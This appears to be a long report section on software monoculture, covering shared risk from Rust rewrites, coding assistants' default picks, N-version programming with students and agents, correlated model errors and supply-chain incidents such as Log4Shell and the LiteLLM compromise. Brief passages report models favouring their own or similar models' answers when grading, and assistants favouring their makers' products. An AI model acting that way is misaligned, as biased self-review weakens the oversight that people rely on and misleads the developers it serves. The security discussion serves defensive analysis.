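The firewall example gives a rough idea of how much new shared risk would be acceptable. If all ten makers rewrite their products in Rust, they eliminate their memory errors, which make up about two thirds of their flaws. Each product's yearly risk falls from 5% to about 1.7%, but a flaw in Rust's shared parts could now bring down all ten. At *a* = 1, where damage equals the number of victims, the rewrite reduces expected damage if the yearly chance of such a shared failure is below 3.3%. At *a* = 2 the limit is about 0.5%, and at *a* = 3 it is about 0.1%.

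A limit of 0.1% is strict, but it assumes that the ten C products originally had nothing in common. If a tenth of their failures came from a C library they all used, and the makers rewrote that library too, the limit at *a* = 3 would rise to about 0.4%.

Nobody knows the real yearly risk of a flaw that would bring down most programs written in Rust. The flaws found so far suggest that it is low, since each affects only programs that do something particular, such as running batch files or unpacking archives. Rust has had no such flaw in the 11 years since version 1.0, but there would be a 57% chance of that even if the yearly risk were 5%.

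What becomes shared also depends on the component. Replacing giflib or zlib, a compression library used in a huge range of software, with a Rust version exchanges one widely shared library for a safer one. In the Pixel modem, moving to Rust introduced a shared component where there may not have been one before. Using rustc adds a shared component almost everywhere, but a compiler is much harder to exploit than an image decoder.

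Replacement libraries also need maintainers, as tokio-tar showed. The Trifecta Tech Foundation maintains Rust versions of zlib and several other common tools. In *Trifecta Tech Foundation welcomes Google as Gold Sponsor*, Jonkers (2026) thanks Google for a "significant contribution" of €40,000 a year, which would not pay for one full-time engineer at Google.

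## How coding assistants make separate codebases alike

A company that moves to Rust can list the components it will share with everyone else who made the move. Coding assistants also make software more alike, but the similarities are harder to list because they depend on which decisions each developer leaves to the assistant.

### How many developers use the same assistant

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026). Between May and July 2026, 39% of them used Anthropic's Claude Code at work, 21% used GitHub Copilot, 16% used OpenAI's Codex and 12% used Cursor. JetBrains' earlier report, *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?*, put Copilot first in January 2026 with 29%, while Claude Code and Cursor each had 18%.

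Developers could name several tools, so these percentages aren't market shares. Together with the figures for JetBrains' own tools, OpenCode and Google Antigravity, they add up to 110%, even though a tenth of developers didn't use a coding agent even once a week. The tool each developer uses most is a better measure of concentration, and for 31% that was Claude Code. That share is well above CrowdStrike's 18% of the endpoint market and far below the 80 to 90% of Ukrainian firms that used M.E.Doc.

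Developers don't seem to be locked in to their tools, since Claude Code's share of developers rose from about 3% to 39% in roughly a year. But the market became more concentrated as they switched, with the leading tool's share rising from 29% in January to 39% by the summer.

Counts of public code make the concentration look much worse, in large part because the tools label their work differently. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found 225.8 million commits (saved changes) and pull requests (proposed changes) on GitHub that carried a coding agent's mark, and 83% of them came from Claude Code. Claude Code signs its commits by default but Codex doesn't, so for Codex, Amplifying counts only the pull requests that its cloud service opens. Claude Code also makes about 45 commits for each pull request, against about two for Copilot. Codex leads in pull requests opened by agents,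 with 5.1 million, while Claude Code has 4.2 million, or about a third of the total. Even those figures are shaky, since Amplifying estimates that 1.9 million pull requests with Claude Code's mark appeared in a single week of November.

A count of tools also doesn't show how many models developers depend on, since rival assistants can run on the same model. JetBrains' Junie CLI lets users switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, so two people with the same tool may use different models. A tool's home country doesn't show where its model comes from either. KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases* describes two American products that ran on Chinese models. The number of people who use a tool matters if the assistant program itself has a flaw, but the model probably matters more for habits in the code the assistant writes. Neither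 JetBrains survey counts models.

### What an assistant picks when nobody tells it

*What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) reports a February test of Claude Code's default choices by the research firm Amplifying. The researchers gave Claude Code four small starter projects and asked questions such as "i need a database, what should i use", never naming a product. The 2,430 answers came from only 100 questions, repeated across projects, three Claude models and three runs. The researchers could identify one main choice in 2,073 answers.

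For some services, Claude Code almost always gave the same answer. It chose GitHub Actions, which automatically tests and builds code, in 152 of 162 answers, and Stripe for payments in 64 of 70. GitLab CI and CircleCI, two established rivals of GitHub Actions, were never its top choice. Its defaults varied with the project and, to some extent, the wording of the question. For hosting, it always chose Vercel for the JavaScript web projects but usually chose Railway for the Python one. Rephrasing a question changed the top choice about a quarter of the time.

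Overall, Claude Code most often chose to write custom code instead of using a product. Custom code accounted for 252 picks, or 12%. The total is high partly because custom code can be picked a few times in each of many categories, while GitHub Actions can be picked in only one. But custom code was also the most common pick for logins and for feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on and off.

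Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* tested two later Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, on the same questions, and custom code rose to about 21% of picks for both. The older Sonnet 4.5 had never written its own cache, a store of recent results that saves a program from repeating work, but Fable 5 did in 16 of 28 answers. Fable 5's choices of outside services were sometimes even more uniform than before, with GitHub Actions getting all 55 picks in its category and Stripe all 21 in its own. Agreement fell elsewhere, and the most popular kit of ready-made interface parts dropped from 90% of picks to 52%.

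None of this proves that assistants are making software more concentrated, because Amplifying didn't ask human developers the same questions. Many of them would presumably choose Stripe too. Some defaults also differ from what is already popular. In the February test, Claude Code's first choice was never Redux, a long-established tool for managing data in web apps. While old projects keep Redux and new ones use something else, software as a whole becomes more varied.

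A new model can also change a default for all its users at once. To connect a JavaScript project to a database, Sonnet 4.5 usually chose the Prisma package, but Opus 4.6 chose a newer one, Drizzle, every time. This change didn't require anyone to find a fault in Prisma. If Drizzle turned out to have a serious flaw, many new projects built with Opus 4.6 could share it.

Amplifying sells this kind of measurement to companies that make developer tools, and warns them in its reports that they may become invisible if assistants don't pick their tools. It therefore benefits if readers think defaults matter a lot. In the February test, it also used Claude Code to classify Claude Code's own answers, although Ong and Vikati checked 50 of the custom-code answers by hand and judged about 80% of them genuine.

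### Rival assistants with similar defaults

Choosing a less common assistant might help a company avoid common defaults. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compared the two assistants in 12 categories and found the same top choice in seven. Six of those shared choices were custom code, so the only shared outside product was Grafana, for collecting logs.

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, found more agreement on products when they compared Claude Sonnet 5 with two Chinese models. On questions in English, any two of the three named the same main product about 60% of the time. Even when Ong and Vikati repeated a question to the same model, the main answer stayed the same only 79% of the time for Sonnet 5, 70% for Kimi and 65% for GLM. Switching from GLM to Kimi therefore changed the answer only slightly more often than asking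 GLM again.

A default reaches more developers when every assistant shares it. If half of developers leave a choice to their assistant, a default found only in Claude Code would reach about 20% of developers (half of the 39% who use it). A default found in every assistant would reach about 45% (half of the 90% who use coding agents at least weekly), and a company couldn't avoid it by switching assistants.

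When the same questions were asked in Chinese, Chinese suppliers appeared in 24% of Sonnet 5's answers, 33% of Kimi's and 49% of GLM's, compared with 1 to 3% in English. Tests in English therefore probably overstate how alike the world's new software is becoming.

Some of the clearest differences between assistants involved products that their makers own. Codex suggested Statsig, which OpenAI had bought, in 27% of answers about feature flags, while Claude Code never put it first. Claude Code chose Bun, which Anthropic owns, in 63% of answers about tools for running JavaScript, against 13% for Codex. Amplifying notes that ownership may not be the cause, since the amount of documentation in the training data could have the same effect. Amplifying also reports that Dots, an OpenAI agent that builds apps, defaults to OpenAI's platform, which runs on Cloudflare.

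When Ong and Vikati asked which company's AI model an app should use, Claude Code chose Anthropic's all 60 times. A company that follows this advice depends on Anthropic for both its product and the tool it would use to repair it, so a single outage could disable both.

### When the assistant writes its own version

Suppose 1,000 firms need a login page. If they all use the same login package, one bug or bad update can expose all of them. If an assistant writes a separate login page for each firm, no package supplier can break all 1,000 at once, but any mistake the assistant tends to make will appear in many of the pages.

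That mistake is harder to repair than a flaw in a package. A package's maintainers can publish one fix, and automatic tools can warn everyone who still has the old version. The custom login pages have no common name or version number, and most are in private code that outsiders can't search. But an attacker can try the same attack on every site without seeing the code.

Some custom code is also only a temporary alternative to shared products. Each of Fable 5's 16 caches came with a note naming Redis, a widely used data store, as a later replacement.

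Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, looked directly for recurring weaknesses. In April they had Claude Code and Codex each build the same web app six times, three times on each of two frameworks (ready-made foundations for apps). They specified the features, left most security choices open, and ran 33 automated attack tests on the results. None of the 12 apps limited how fast someone could guess passwords, and none sent certain standard headers that tell browsers to block some kinds of attack.

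Twelve apps are a small sample. If assistants limited password guesses in a fifth of the apps they wrote, there would be about a 7% chance of finding no such limit in 12 apps. Human programmers forget these limits too, and the test didn't compare the assistants with humans. But an attacker who knows that AI-written apps often lack a limit has good reason to try guessing passwords on all of them.

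The assistants differed in other respects. Claude Code always protected stored passwords with a bcrypt package, while Codex always used functions built into the language or its runtime. Both methods are sound, and a flaw in one of the bcrypt packages wouldn't affect Codex's apps. For login tokens, which prove that a user has signed in, Codex wrote its own code in two of its six apps. One version didn't check the signing method named in the token, and it compared signatures in a way that could in theory leak information through timing. Standard code scanners missed these weaknesses and reported no problems in any of the 12 apps.

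The choice of framework made more difference than the choice of assistant. Apps built with FastAPI passed 92 to 96% of the tests of stated requirements. Those built with Next.js, which leaves more security work to the programmer, averaged about 74%. Roughly half of that gap came from protections that FastAPI supplies automatically. A shared component with good defaults can therefore prevent mistakes that assistants would otherwise repeat in thousands of separate programs.

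### Finished code on Kaggle

In all of these tests the assistant made its choices alone, but real developers may edit or reject its code. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, instead studied 61,565 finished programs that people submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, which makes their solutions easier to compare.

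The clearest change was in the number programmers choose to start a random number generator. Setting this number, called a seed, makes a machine-learning program produce the same "random" numbers every time it runs, and almost any value will do. Many programmers already used 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel, but its share grew much faster after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By May 2026, 91.9% of the submissions that set a seed used 42. Burtch's estimates imply that the share would have been about 56% if the earlier trend had continued.

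He then compared whole programs in two ways, after removing comments and hiding the seed values. The first, TF-IDF, counts words and pairs of neighbouring words in the code and gives more weight to those that few other programs contain, so programs that share unusual names and phrases score as similar. For the second, an AI model trained to search code turns each program into a list of 1,024 numbers, and programs that do similar things get similar lists.

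Burtch tested both measures on 25 artificial programs that combined five machine-learning methods with five naming styles. When two programs used the same names but different methods, the average distance between them was 0.10 on the word measure and 0.27 on the AI measure. When they used the same method but different names, it was 0.75 on the word measure and 0.03 on the AI measure. So the word measure mostly detects how people write code, while the AI measure mostly detects what the code does.

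Submissions to the same contest grew more alike on the word measure. The average distance between them started at 0.78, and by May 2026 it was about 0.07 lower than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued. The AI measure showed no statistically significant change. Burtch concludes that assistants are standardising how contestants express their solutions but not the strategies they choose.

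The part about strategies is less certain. The estimated change on the AI measure is also slightly negative, and its margin of error includes a fall as large as the one on the word measure. Contests with more signs of AI use had somewhat more similar strategies. But Burtch also estimated how many independent ways a contest's programs differ, and that number didn't shrink on the AI measure. A large convergence in strategy is therefore unlikely, though a small one is quite possible.

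Burtch's explanation is that contestants' code converges only in the choices they leave to the assistant. A contestant might tell the assistant which learning algorithm to use but not specify the seed, how to load the data or what to call the variables. Names, libraries and the code for loading and plotting data all became more alike, while calls to machine-learning algorithms did not.

For security, the libraries matter most of these. Burtch treats library names as part of a program's syntax, and these names converged as much as anything else he measured, so contestants with very different strategies may still depend on the same package.

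Unlike most paid work, Kaggle contests reward people for being different. Burtch suggests that approaches may converge more in routine work, where a developer who wants a bug fixed may not care how. Other people don't always check these choices either. Amplifying sampled 268 merged pull requests by agents, from public projects that belonged to organisations or had at least ten stars, and found that 56% had no human reviewer other than the author.

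The contests also provide a rare measurement of shared failure. During a contest, Kaggle scores programs on a public set of test data but decides the final ranking on a hidden set, where programs tuned too closely to the public data do worse. The typical drop was no larger in contests with similar programs than in those with varied ones, but severe drops were about twice as common in the most uniform contests, as you would expect from a monoculture. Burtch cautions that this is only a correlation. Most of the variation in similarity comes from differences between the contests' tasks, not from AI.

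### Do the same flaws recur in unrelated projects?

Measuring how often assistants repeat a flaw in real projects is hard because researchers must first identify which code AI wrote. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for changes made between 2022 and 2025 to 1,000 of the most popular GitHub projects, and for more than 7,000 code changes linked to known vulnerabilities. They write that near-identical insecure templates recur across unrelated projects. That would be strong evidence that a shared model can spread a flaw, but they give no count of such templates in their results.

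Wang and colleagues' detector also makes too many errors to identify AI-written code reliably. It combines five existing detectors of AI-written text. They tested it on a balanced set of files from 11 AI models and files that people wrote between 2008 and 2010, before such models existed. It recognised 72% of the AI files, but its precision of 0.716 implies that it also labelled about 29% of the human files as AI.

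A project with no AI code could therefore appear to be 29% AI-written. The detector labelled 25% of Java files and 27% of C files in the GitHub projects as AI-written, which is below its false-alarm rate, so these figures are not evidence that AI wrote any of them. It also attributed 60 to 68% of contributions to AI throughout 2022, although ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of November. One part of the paper reports that AI introduced more vulnerabilities than it fixed in every language, but another reports the reverse for 2022.

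Some of the results on types of flaw may still be real. Among the vulnerable samples, the detector labelled as AI-written about half of those with one kind of output-escaping mistake and 43% of those with one kind of weak cryptography. But two programs can both use weak cryptography without containing the same code, and an exploit for one may not work on the other.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* has the same limitation. It describes a test in which agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each worked on two realistic apps without security guidance, and ten categories of vulnerability kept recurring. An attacker familiar with these categories knows what to look for, but still has to find the particular flaw in each program.

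### Invented packages

Assistants can also repeat mistakes in package names. In 2025, Spracklen and colleagues reported that code-writing models sometimes tell developers to install packages that don't exist, and that the same invented names recur. An attacker can register a recurring name and publish malware under it, and the next developer who follows the same advice installs the malware. The danger comes largely from the repetition, because an attacker would have little chance of guessing a name invented at random.

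Agents that install packages and run the code themselves are partly protected, because trying to install a package that doesn't exist produces an error. But once somebody registers the invented name, the installation succeeds. A study from 2025 is a poor guide to how often the models of late 2026 still invent names. These newer models use more custom code, so they have fewer occasions to name a package.

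### Which kinds of likeness matter for security

Many visible similarities between programs have no effect on whether they fail together. Using the same variable names, for example, does not give programs a common weakness. Programs that look completely different can still fail at the same time if they rely on the same payment service.

| What the programs share | Example | What could go wrong for many at once | How a repair reaches everyone |
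|---|---|---|---|
| An online service | GitHub Actions, Stripe | An outage or a break-in at the supplier | The supplier repairs it for all customers |
| A package | Drizzle | A flaw or a malicious update | Each project installs a new version |
| A mistake in custom code | No limit on password guesses | The same attack on many sites | Each owner has to find and fix it separately |
| Names and style | Variable names | Normally nothing | No repair needed |

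Shared services are the most likely cause of a sudden simultaneous failure, and the Amplifying tests found some of the strongest agreement on them. Custom code avoids that danger because no supplier can change it overnight. Its main risk is correlated exploitation, which usually takes an attacker longer because the copies differ in detail and sit on separate sites.

Whether a default is harmless can also depend on where the assistant uses it. A seed of 42 does no damage in a Kaggle contest. If an assistant used a fixed seed in code that generates password-reset links, an attacker could predict the links on every site with that code. Burtch found no such case, but his explanation suggests expecting them in details that developers don't think to specify. A company can make some of these choices itself by telling the assistant to limit login attempts or to use a particular random-number function,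 but only for details that someone has thought of.

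## Whether different AI models make different mistakes

A company could ask a second AI model to look for the details that nobody specified, but this helps only if the second model doesn't overlook the same things as the first. The benefit of model diversity, meaning the use of AI models from different developers for the same kind of work, always depends on this condition. Software engineers once hoped that separate teams of people would make different mistakes, and two researchers tested this in the 1980s.

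### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. The usual argument for this method rests on the assumption that the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a test of that assumption.

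Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

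The versions were reliable. Six never failed, and on average a version failed about 700 times in the million tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed together. The shared failures occurred across both universities, and some came from subtle mistakes. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers.

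Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They blamed what he called a "casual programming process" and said that a stricter one would have removed most of the faults. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes such a process, which isolates the teams from one another and requires their programs to differ. In his group's experiment with six versions, only one pair was identical among the 82 faults that developers removed before accepting the programs.

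Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because a vote compares outputs and two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that Avizienis's group had tested whether programs fail independently. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs that, like theirs, rejected independence. That study used a process similar to the one Avizienis favoured, and one of the critics was among its researchers. This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, careless students can't fully explain the shared failures.

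Knight and Leveson did find that voting helped. In their reply, they reported that a vote of three of their versions failed about 40 times in a million on average, roughly 18 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have badly overestimated the system's reliability.

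### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained that this can happen even if no team copies another, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. Averaged over all inputs, one version fails with probability E[θ], and two versions chosen separately both fail with probability E[θ²]. If their failures were independent, they would both fail with probability (E[θ])². The difference, E[θ²] − (E[θ])², is the variance of θ, so two versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, unless every input is equally hard.

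Suppose one input in ten is hard, each version fails on a hard input with probability θ = 0.5, and no version fails on the rest. A single version then fails on 5% of inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on 0.05², or 0.25%, of them. They actually fail together on 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5%, which is ten times as often.

A majority vote of three versions fails on 5% of inputs, the same as a single version, because on a hard input each version is wrong half the time and so is the majority. If θ were 0.6 on the hard inputs, most versions would get them wrong, and voting would raise the failure rate from 6% to 6.5%. But if the original 5% came from a quarter of the inputs with θ = 0.2, most versions would get those inputs right, and voting would cut the rate to 2.6%.

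The versions don't have to share a library or a supplier for this to happen, so an inventory of shared components won't reveal it.

Deliberately different methods can do better. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop in different ways. If θ_A and θ_B are the chances of failure under methods A and B, the chance that both fail is

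E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose each method finds a tenth of the inputs hard, again with a 50% failure rate. If it is the same tenth, they fail together on 2.5% of inputs. If only a tenth of the hard inputs coincide, they fail together on 0.25%, the rate expected if their failures were independent. If none coincide, they never fail together, which is better than independence. It is hard to know in advance which methods differ in this way.

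### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They used five agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model tried to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 acceptance tests.

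| Per million inputs | Student programs, 1986 | Agent programs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures of one version | about 702 | about 387 |
| Average failures of a vote of three | about 40 | about 131 |

Agents appear to share more mistakes than people, since voting cut the students' failures about 18-fold and the agents' only threefold (last two rows). The agents' failures were more concentrated, with large groups of versions failing on exactly the same inputs. The count of shared failures misses this because it treats an input on which two versions fail the same as one on which fifteen fail. By that count, shared failures were ten times as common among the students' programs as they would be if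 the programs failed independently, but less than four times as common among the agents'.

Even the threefold gain slightly overstates the benefit of voting, because one bad version produced 10,469 failures, more than half the total for all 48. Few other versions shared its mistakes, so voting removed nearly all of them. The other 47 versions averaged about 173 failures, not very far above the 131 for a vote of three.

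The main shared mistake was in geometry. Two of the program's conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) lie almost on a straight line. A circle of radius 1 contains them all, but the one that passes through all three has a radius of about 5. A program with this mistake could wrongly treat a circle of radius 2 as too small.

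Changing the language or the agent did little to prevent versions from failing on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues found 146 pairs of versions in different languages in which both failed at least once, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The failures matched exactly in 65% of pairs from the same agent system and 55% of pairs from different systems. An attacker who found an input that made one company's program fail could therefore try it on a rival's, even if the rival had used a different agent and language.

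Codex was an exception, because none of its 11 accepted versions failed. On this task, using Codex alone would have been better than a vote that mixed all the agents. But a single specification isn't enough to show that Codex is generally more reliable. One geometric mistake caused most of the shared failures, so another task could give quite different results.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

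*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. The models produced about 200,000 programs, and the study discarded the 41% that failed basic tests. On average, a remaining program had an 88% chance of passing every test for its problem. A vote among five programs raised this to 91%. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have raised it to roughly 95%, so voting achieved 44% of the gain expected from independent failures. When all five programs came from the same model, it achieved only 24%.

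Choosing different models helped much more than mixing languages, which made a small difference, or asking a model for an unconventional solution, which made almost none. The pair with the largest gain, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of the possible gain with five versions. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 98% alone. The highest-scoring pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, scored 97%. A company that adds a weaker model for variety can therefore get worse results than if it had used only its best one.

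Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. Most of the 34 faulty programs for one problem had the same mistake, even though they failed in 16 different patterns. They used overall figures, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it.

The study didn't compare models with people, so it doesn't show that models share more mistakes than people do. Its estimate of how independent models would perform also assumes that all the tests are equally hard, so the shortfall includes the ordinary effect that Eckhardt and Lee described. Most of the models were small or old even when the study came out in July 2026.

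### Do better models fail more alike?

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had less in common with other models. Two earlier studies of language models suggest the opposite. In 2025, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and reported that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, random choices between them would match only a third of the time. Also in 2025, Goel and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes after adjusting for chance. The adjustment matters because two models that each get 90% of answers right will both be right on 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel and colleagues found that errors become more alike as models become more capable, as Ghanem recounts in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026).

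These findings may be less contradictory than they look. In the contest problems, weak models often made simple mistakes that the strongest avoided. One common mistake was using a method too slow to finish within the time limit, and four of the 12 models produced 209 of the 254 solutions with this mistake. A strong model will therefore look unusual among weak ones, but two strong models may still struggle with the same hard cases.

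Models' mistakes can also become more alike while their shared failures become rarer. Suppose models improve so that only one input in a hundred is hard, instead of one in ten, and θ on the hard ones stays at 0.5. Two models then fail together 100 times as often as independence predicts, up from ten times, but their shared failures fall from 2.5% of inputs to 0.25%. The drop in shared failures is usually more important to a company deciding whether to upgrade both models, while the greater similarity is usually more important to one deciding whether to pay for a second model at all.

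Similar security weaknesses on different platforms are also easy to overinterpret. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini identical requests for three office scripts, which collected product prices from a website, sent emails and sorted files. Claude Code reviewed the nine scripts and found 17 types of weakness. Nine types appeared on all three platforms, and 14 appeared on at least two. Each platform's scripts contained between 12 and 14 types.

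The totals had little room to differ because Kahn and Hastings told Claude Code to list no more than five weaknesses per script, and its 45 findings mean that it listed exactly five every time. Each platform wrote each script only once. Copilot has also relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so it may not be independent of ChatGPT. Some of the weaknesses follow naturally from the request. Many human programmers would also leave out restrictions if someone asked for a script that opens whatever web address a user supplies and didn't mention any. The study does suggest that switching platforms won't reliably add a protection that nobody asked for, which fits the pattern of unspecified details on Kaggle.

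### One model reviewing another's code

Ghanem points out that Littlewood and Miller's reasoning also applies to a writer and a reviewer of code. Suppose a model introduces a flaw in 5% of its coding tasks, all of them among the hardest tenth. A reviewer that misses 20% of flaws, whatever the task, leaves flaws in 1% of tasks. If the reviewer instead has the same weak spots as the model, it might miss 80% of flaws in the hardest tenth but only about 13% elsewhere. Its average miss rate over all tasks is still 20%, but it catches only a fifth of the model's flaws and leaves flaws in 4% of tasks.

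A company can check for this by planting flaws that the first model didn't write. Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the first model's flaws by its miss rate on the planted ones. In the example, the ratio is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. A ratio of 1 would suggest independence, and a lower ratio would mean that the reviewer is especially good at catching the first model's mistakes. The company would have to repeat the test after each model update.

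A reviewer from the same model family as the model that wrote the code is the riskiest choice. Ghanem cites experiments in which models favoured their own answers when grading, and Goel and colleagues found that models also favour answers from models that resemble them. Grading answers is different from looking for bugs, but in the Bun port, the reviewers that passed the faulty `debug_assert!` line were copies of the model that wrote it.

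The voting experiments give a rough idea of how much a different model might help. A vote of three cut the agents' failures by two thirds on the interceptor task, and raised the average score on the contest problems from 88% to 90%. A model reviewing the code could do better than a vote because it can explain a flaw as well as disagree, or worse because it sees the first model's code and may accept its assumptions. Ghanem describes research in which people relied less on a machine's answer if they had to form their own judgement first. It seems sensible to try having the second model write its own solution or tests from the specification before it sees the first one's code.

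Comparing two solutions can help even where voting doesn't. In the example where one input in ten is hard and θ = 0.5, the two versions fail together on 2.5% of inputs, and each fails alone on another 2.5%. A comparison therefore exposes half of each version's failures, and more if the two sometimes give different wrong answers. During development, a disagreement only takes time to investigate. In a running system, it requires a safe response. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway control system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed, but a hospital can't simply stop when its two systems disagree.

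### When another kind of check adds more

A compiler, a test or a mathematical proof can catch a mistake that every model misses. If two models both overlook a use-after-free bug, Rust's compiler will normally still reject the code. Ghanem argues that such tools should take priority over a second model wherever they can check the relevant property, and for memory errors that is clearly right. A second model might miss the same bug, and a developer would have to rerun it after every change, whereas the compiler applies the same rule each time.

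Tests are less dependable, because somebody has to choose the inputs and know the right answers. The largest groups of faulty interceptor programs failed on about 419 inputs in a million. At that rate, 200 random tests have only an 8% chance of catching the mistake, which explains how so many of these programs passed. A test with three points almost in a straight line would probably expose it. But if the model that confused the two circles also writes the test, it may record its own wrong answer as the correct one. A trusted reference program or an example worked out by a person would help more than a hundred extra tests by the same model.

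Proofs cover every input but only the properties someone has written down. Ghanem gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel proven to follow its specification, though the proof still assumes that the hardware works properly. Most companies don't have a specification precise enough for a proof. A compiler also won't detect that a website lets one customer read another's invoices or allows unlimited password guesses. For flaws like these, a second model told to look for missing protections may well be more useful than the compiler.

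People may be useful reviewers because their mistakes differ from those of AI. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, ran automatic code checkers on more than 500,000 samples from people and three AI models. The AI code was simpler and more repetitive, with more leftover debugging code and unused elements, while the human code had more problems with program logic and error handling. This is some evidence for the kind of difference that Littlewood and Miller had in mind, although the models are now old and different types of defect don't prove that people and AI fail on different inputs.

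Neither the automatic checks nor extra versions can correct a wrong specification. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Boeing decided against separately written versions of the software for its 777 airliner partly because keeping them separate would have restricted conversations between software and systems engineers. Boeing relied on those conversations to catch errors in the requirements.

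## Attacks and outages that spread through shared packages and AI tools

A company may use AI models from several developers so that they don't all make the same mistakes, but send all its requests through one package. A popular choice is LiteLLM, a Python package that connects applications to more than a hundred models. In March 2026, attackers put malware into LiteLLM. Using several models did not reduce a company's exposure to the attack.

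Shared software can also spread harm through a mistake in the code or an outage with no attacker. These routes differ in whom they harm and in how much of the damage comes from the software being shared.

### Flaws in common components

Log4j is a free Java package that programs use to record what they do. A flaw made public in December 2021, nicknamed Log4Shell, let attackers take over a server by getting Log4j to record specially written text. Programs record many things that strangers type, such as user names and search terms, so the attack was often easy. Google's open-source team counted about 17,000 Java packages, roughly 4% of the main Java registry, that depended on the vulnerable code. Most got it through another package, so their maintainers often had to wait for someone else to update first.

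The volunteers who maintain Log4j had a fix ready almost immediately, but it was incomplete, and they released three more that month. A US government panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, reported in July 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response, about 16 years of full-time work for one person. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or more. But it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw, and thought attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted. Much of the known burden was the work of finding and replacing Log4j, which organisations had to do whether or not anyone attacked them.

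React, a JavaScript library for building web pages, had a similar flaw four years later. Newer versions of React can run part of an app on the server. On 29 November 2025, a researcher reported that anyone could take over such a server by sending it a malicious request, without logging in. The React team published a fix on 3 December and gave the flaw, CVE-2025-55182, the maximum severity score of 10 (React, 2025). At least six frameworks and build tools contained or relied on the vulnerable packages, including Next.js, React Router and Waku. A company that had chosen Waku over Next.js could therefore still have the flaw, much as browsers built on Chromium share its flaws even when they come from different companies.

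The attack worked reliably in default configurations, according to Snyk's *Security Advisory* (2025), so companies could be vulnerable without having made a mistake of their own. Eight days after the first notice, React (2025) disclosed further flaws in the same packages. Attackers could use them to crash a server or reveal an app's source code. Some of the versions with the first fix also contained these flaws, so companies that had patched quickly had to patch again.

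Amazon saw groups linked to China trying to exploit the first flaw within hours of the announcement. Two days later Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet for weaknesses, counted more than 77,000 addresses that looked vulnerable. Microsoft later said it had found several hundred compromised machines. Attackers probably broke into only a small share of the machines they could have reached, though that share is higher than the ratio of these two counts because Microsoft sees only some of the world's servers. Cloudflare also caused an outage on 5 December by making a change meant to protect its customers from this flaw.

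Java and JavaScript are both memory-safe languages. In both cases the program treated outside data as instructions, which memory safety does nothing to prevent.

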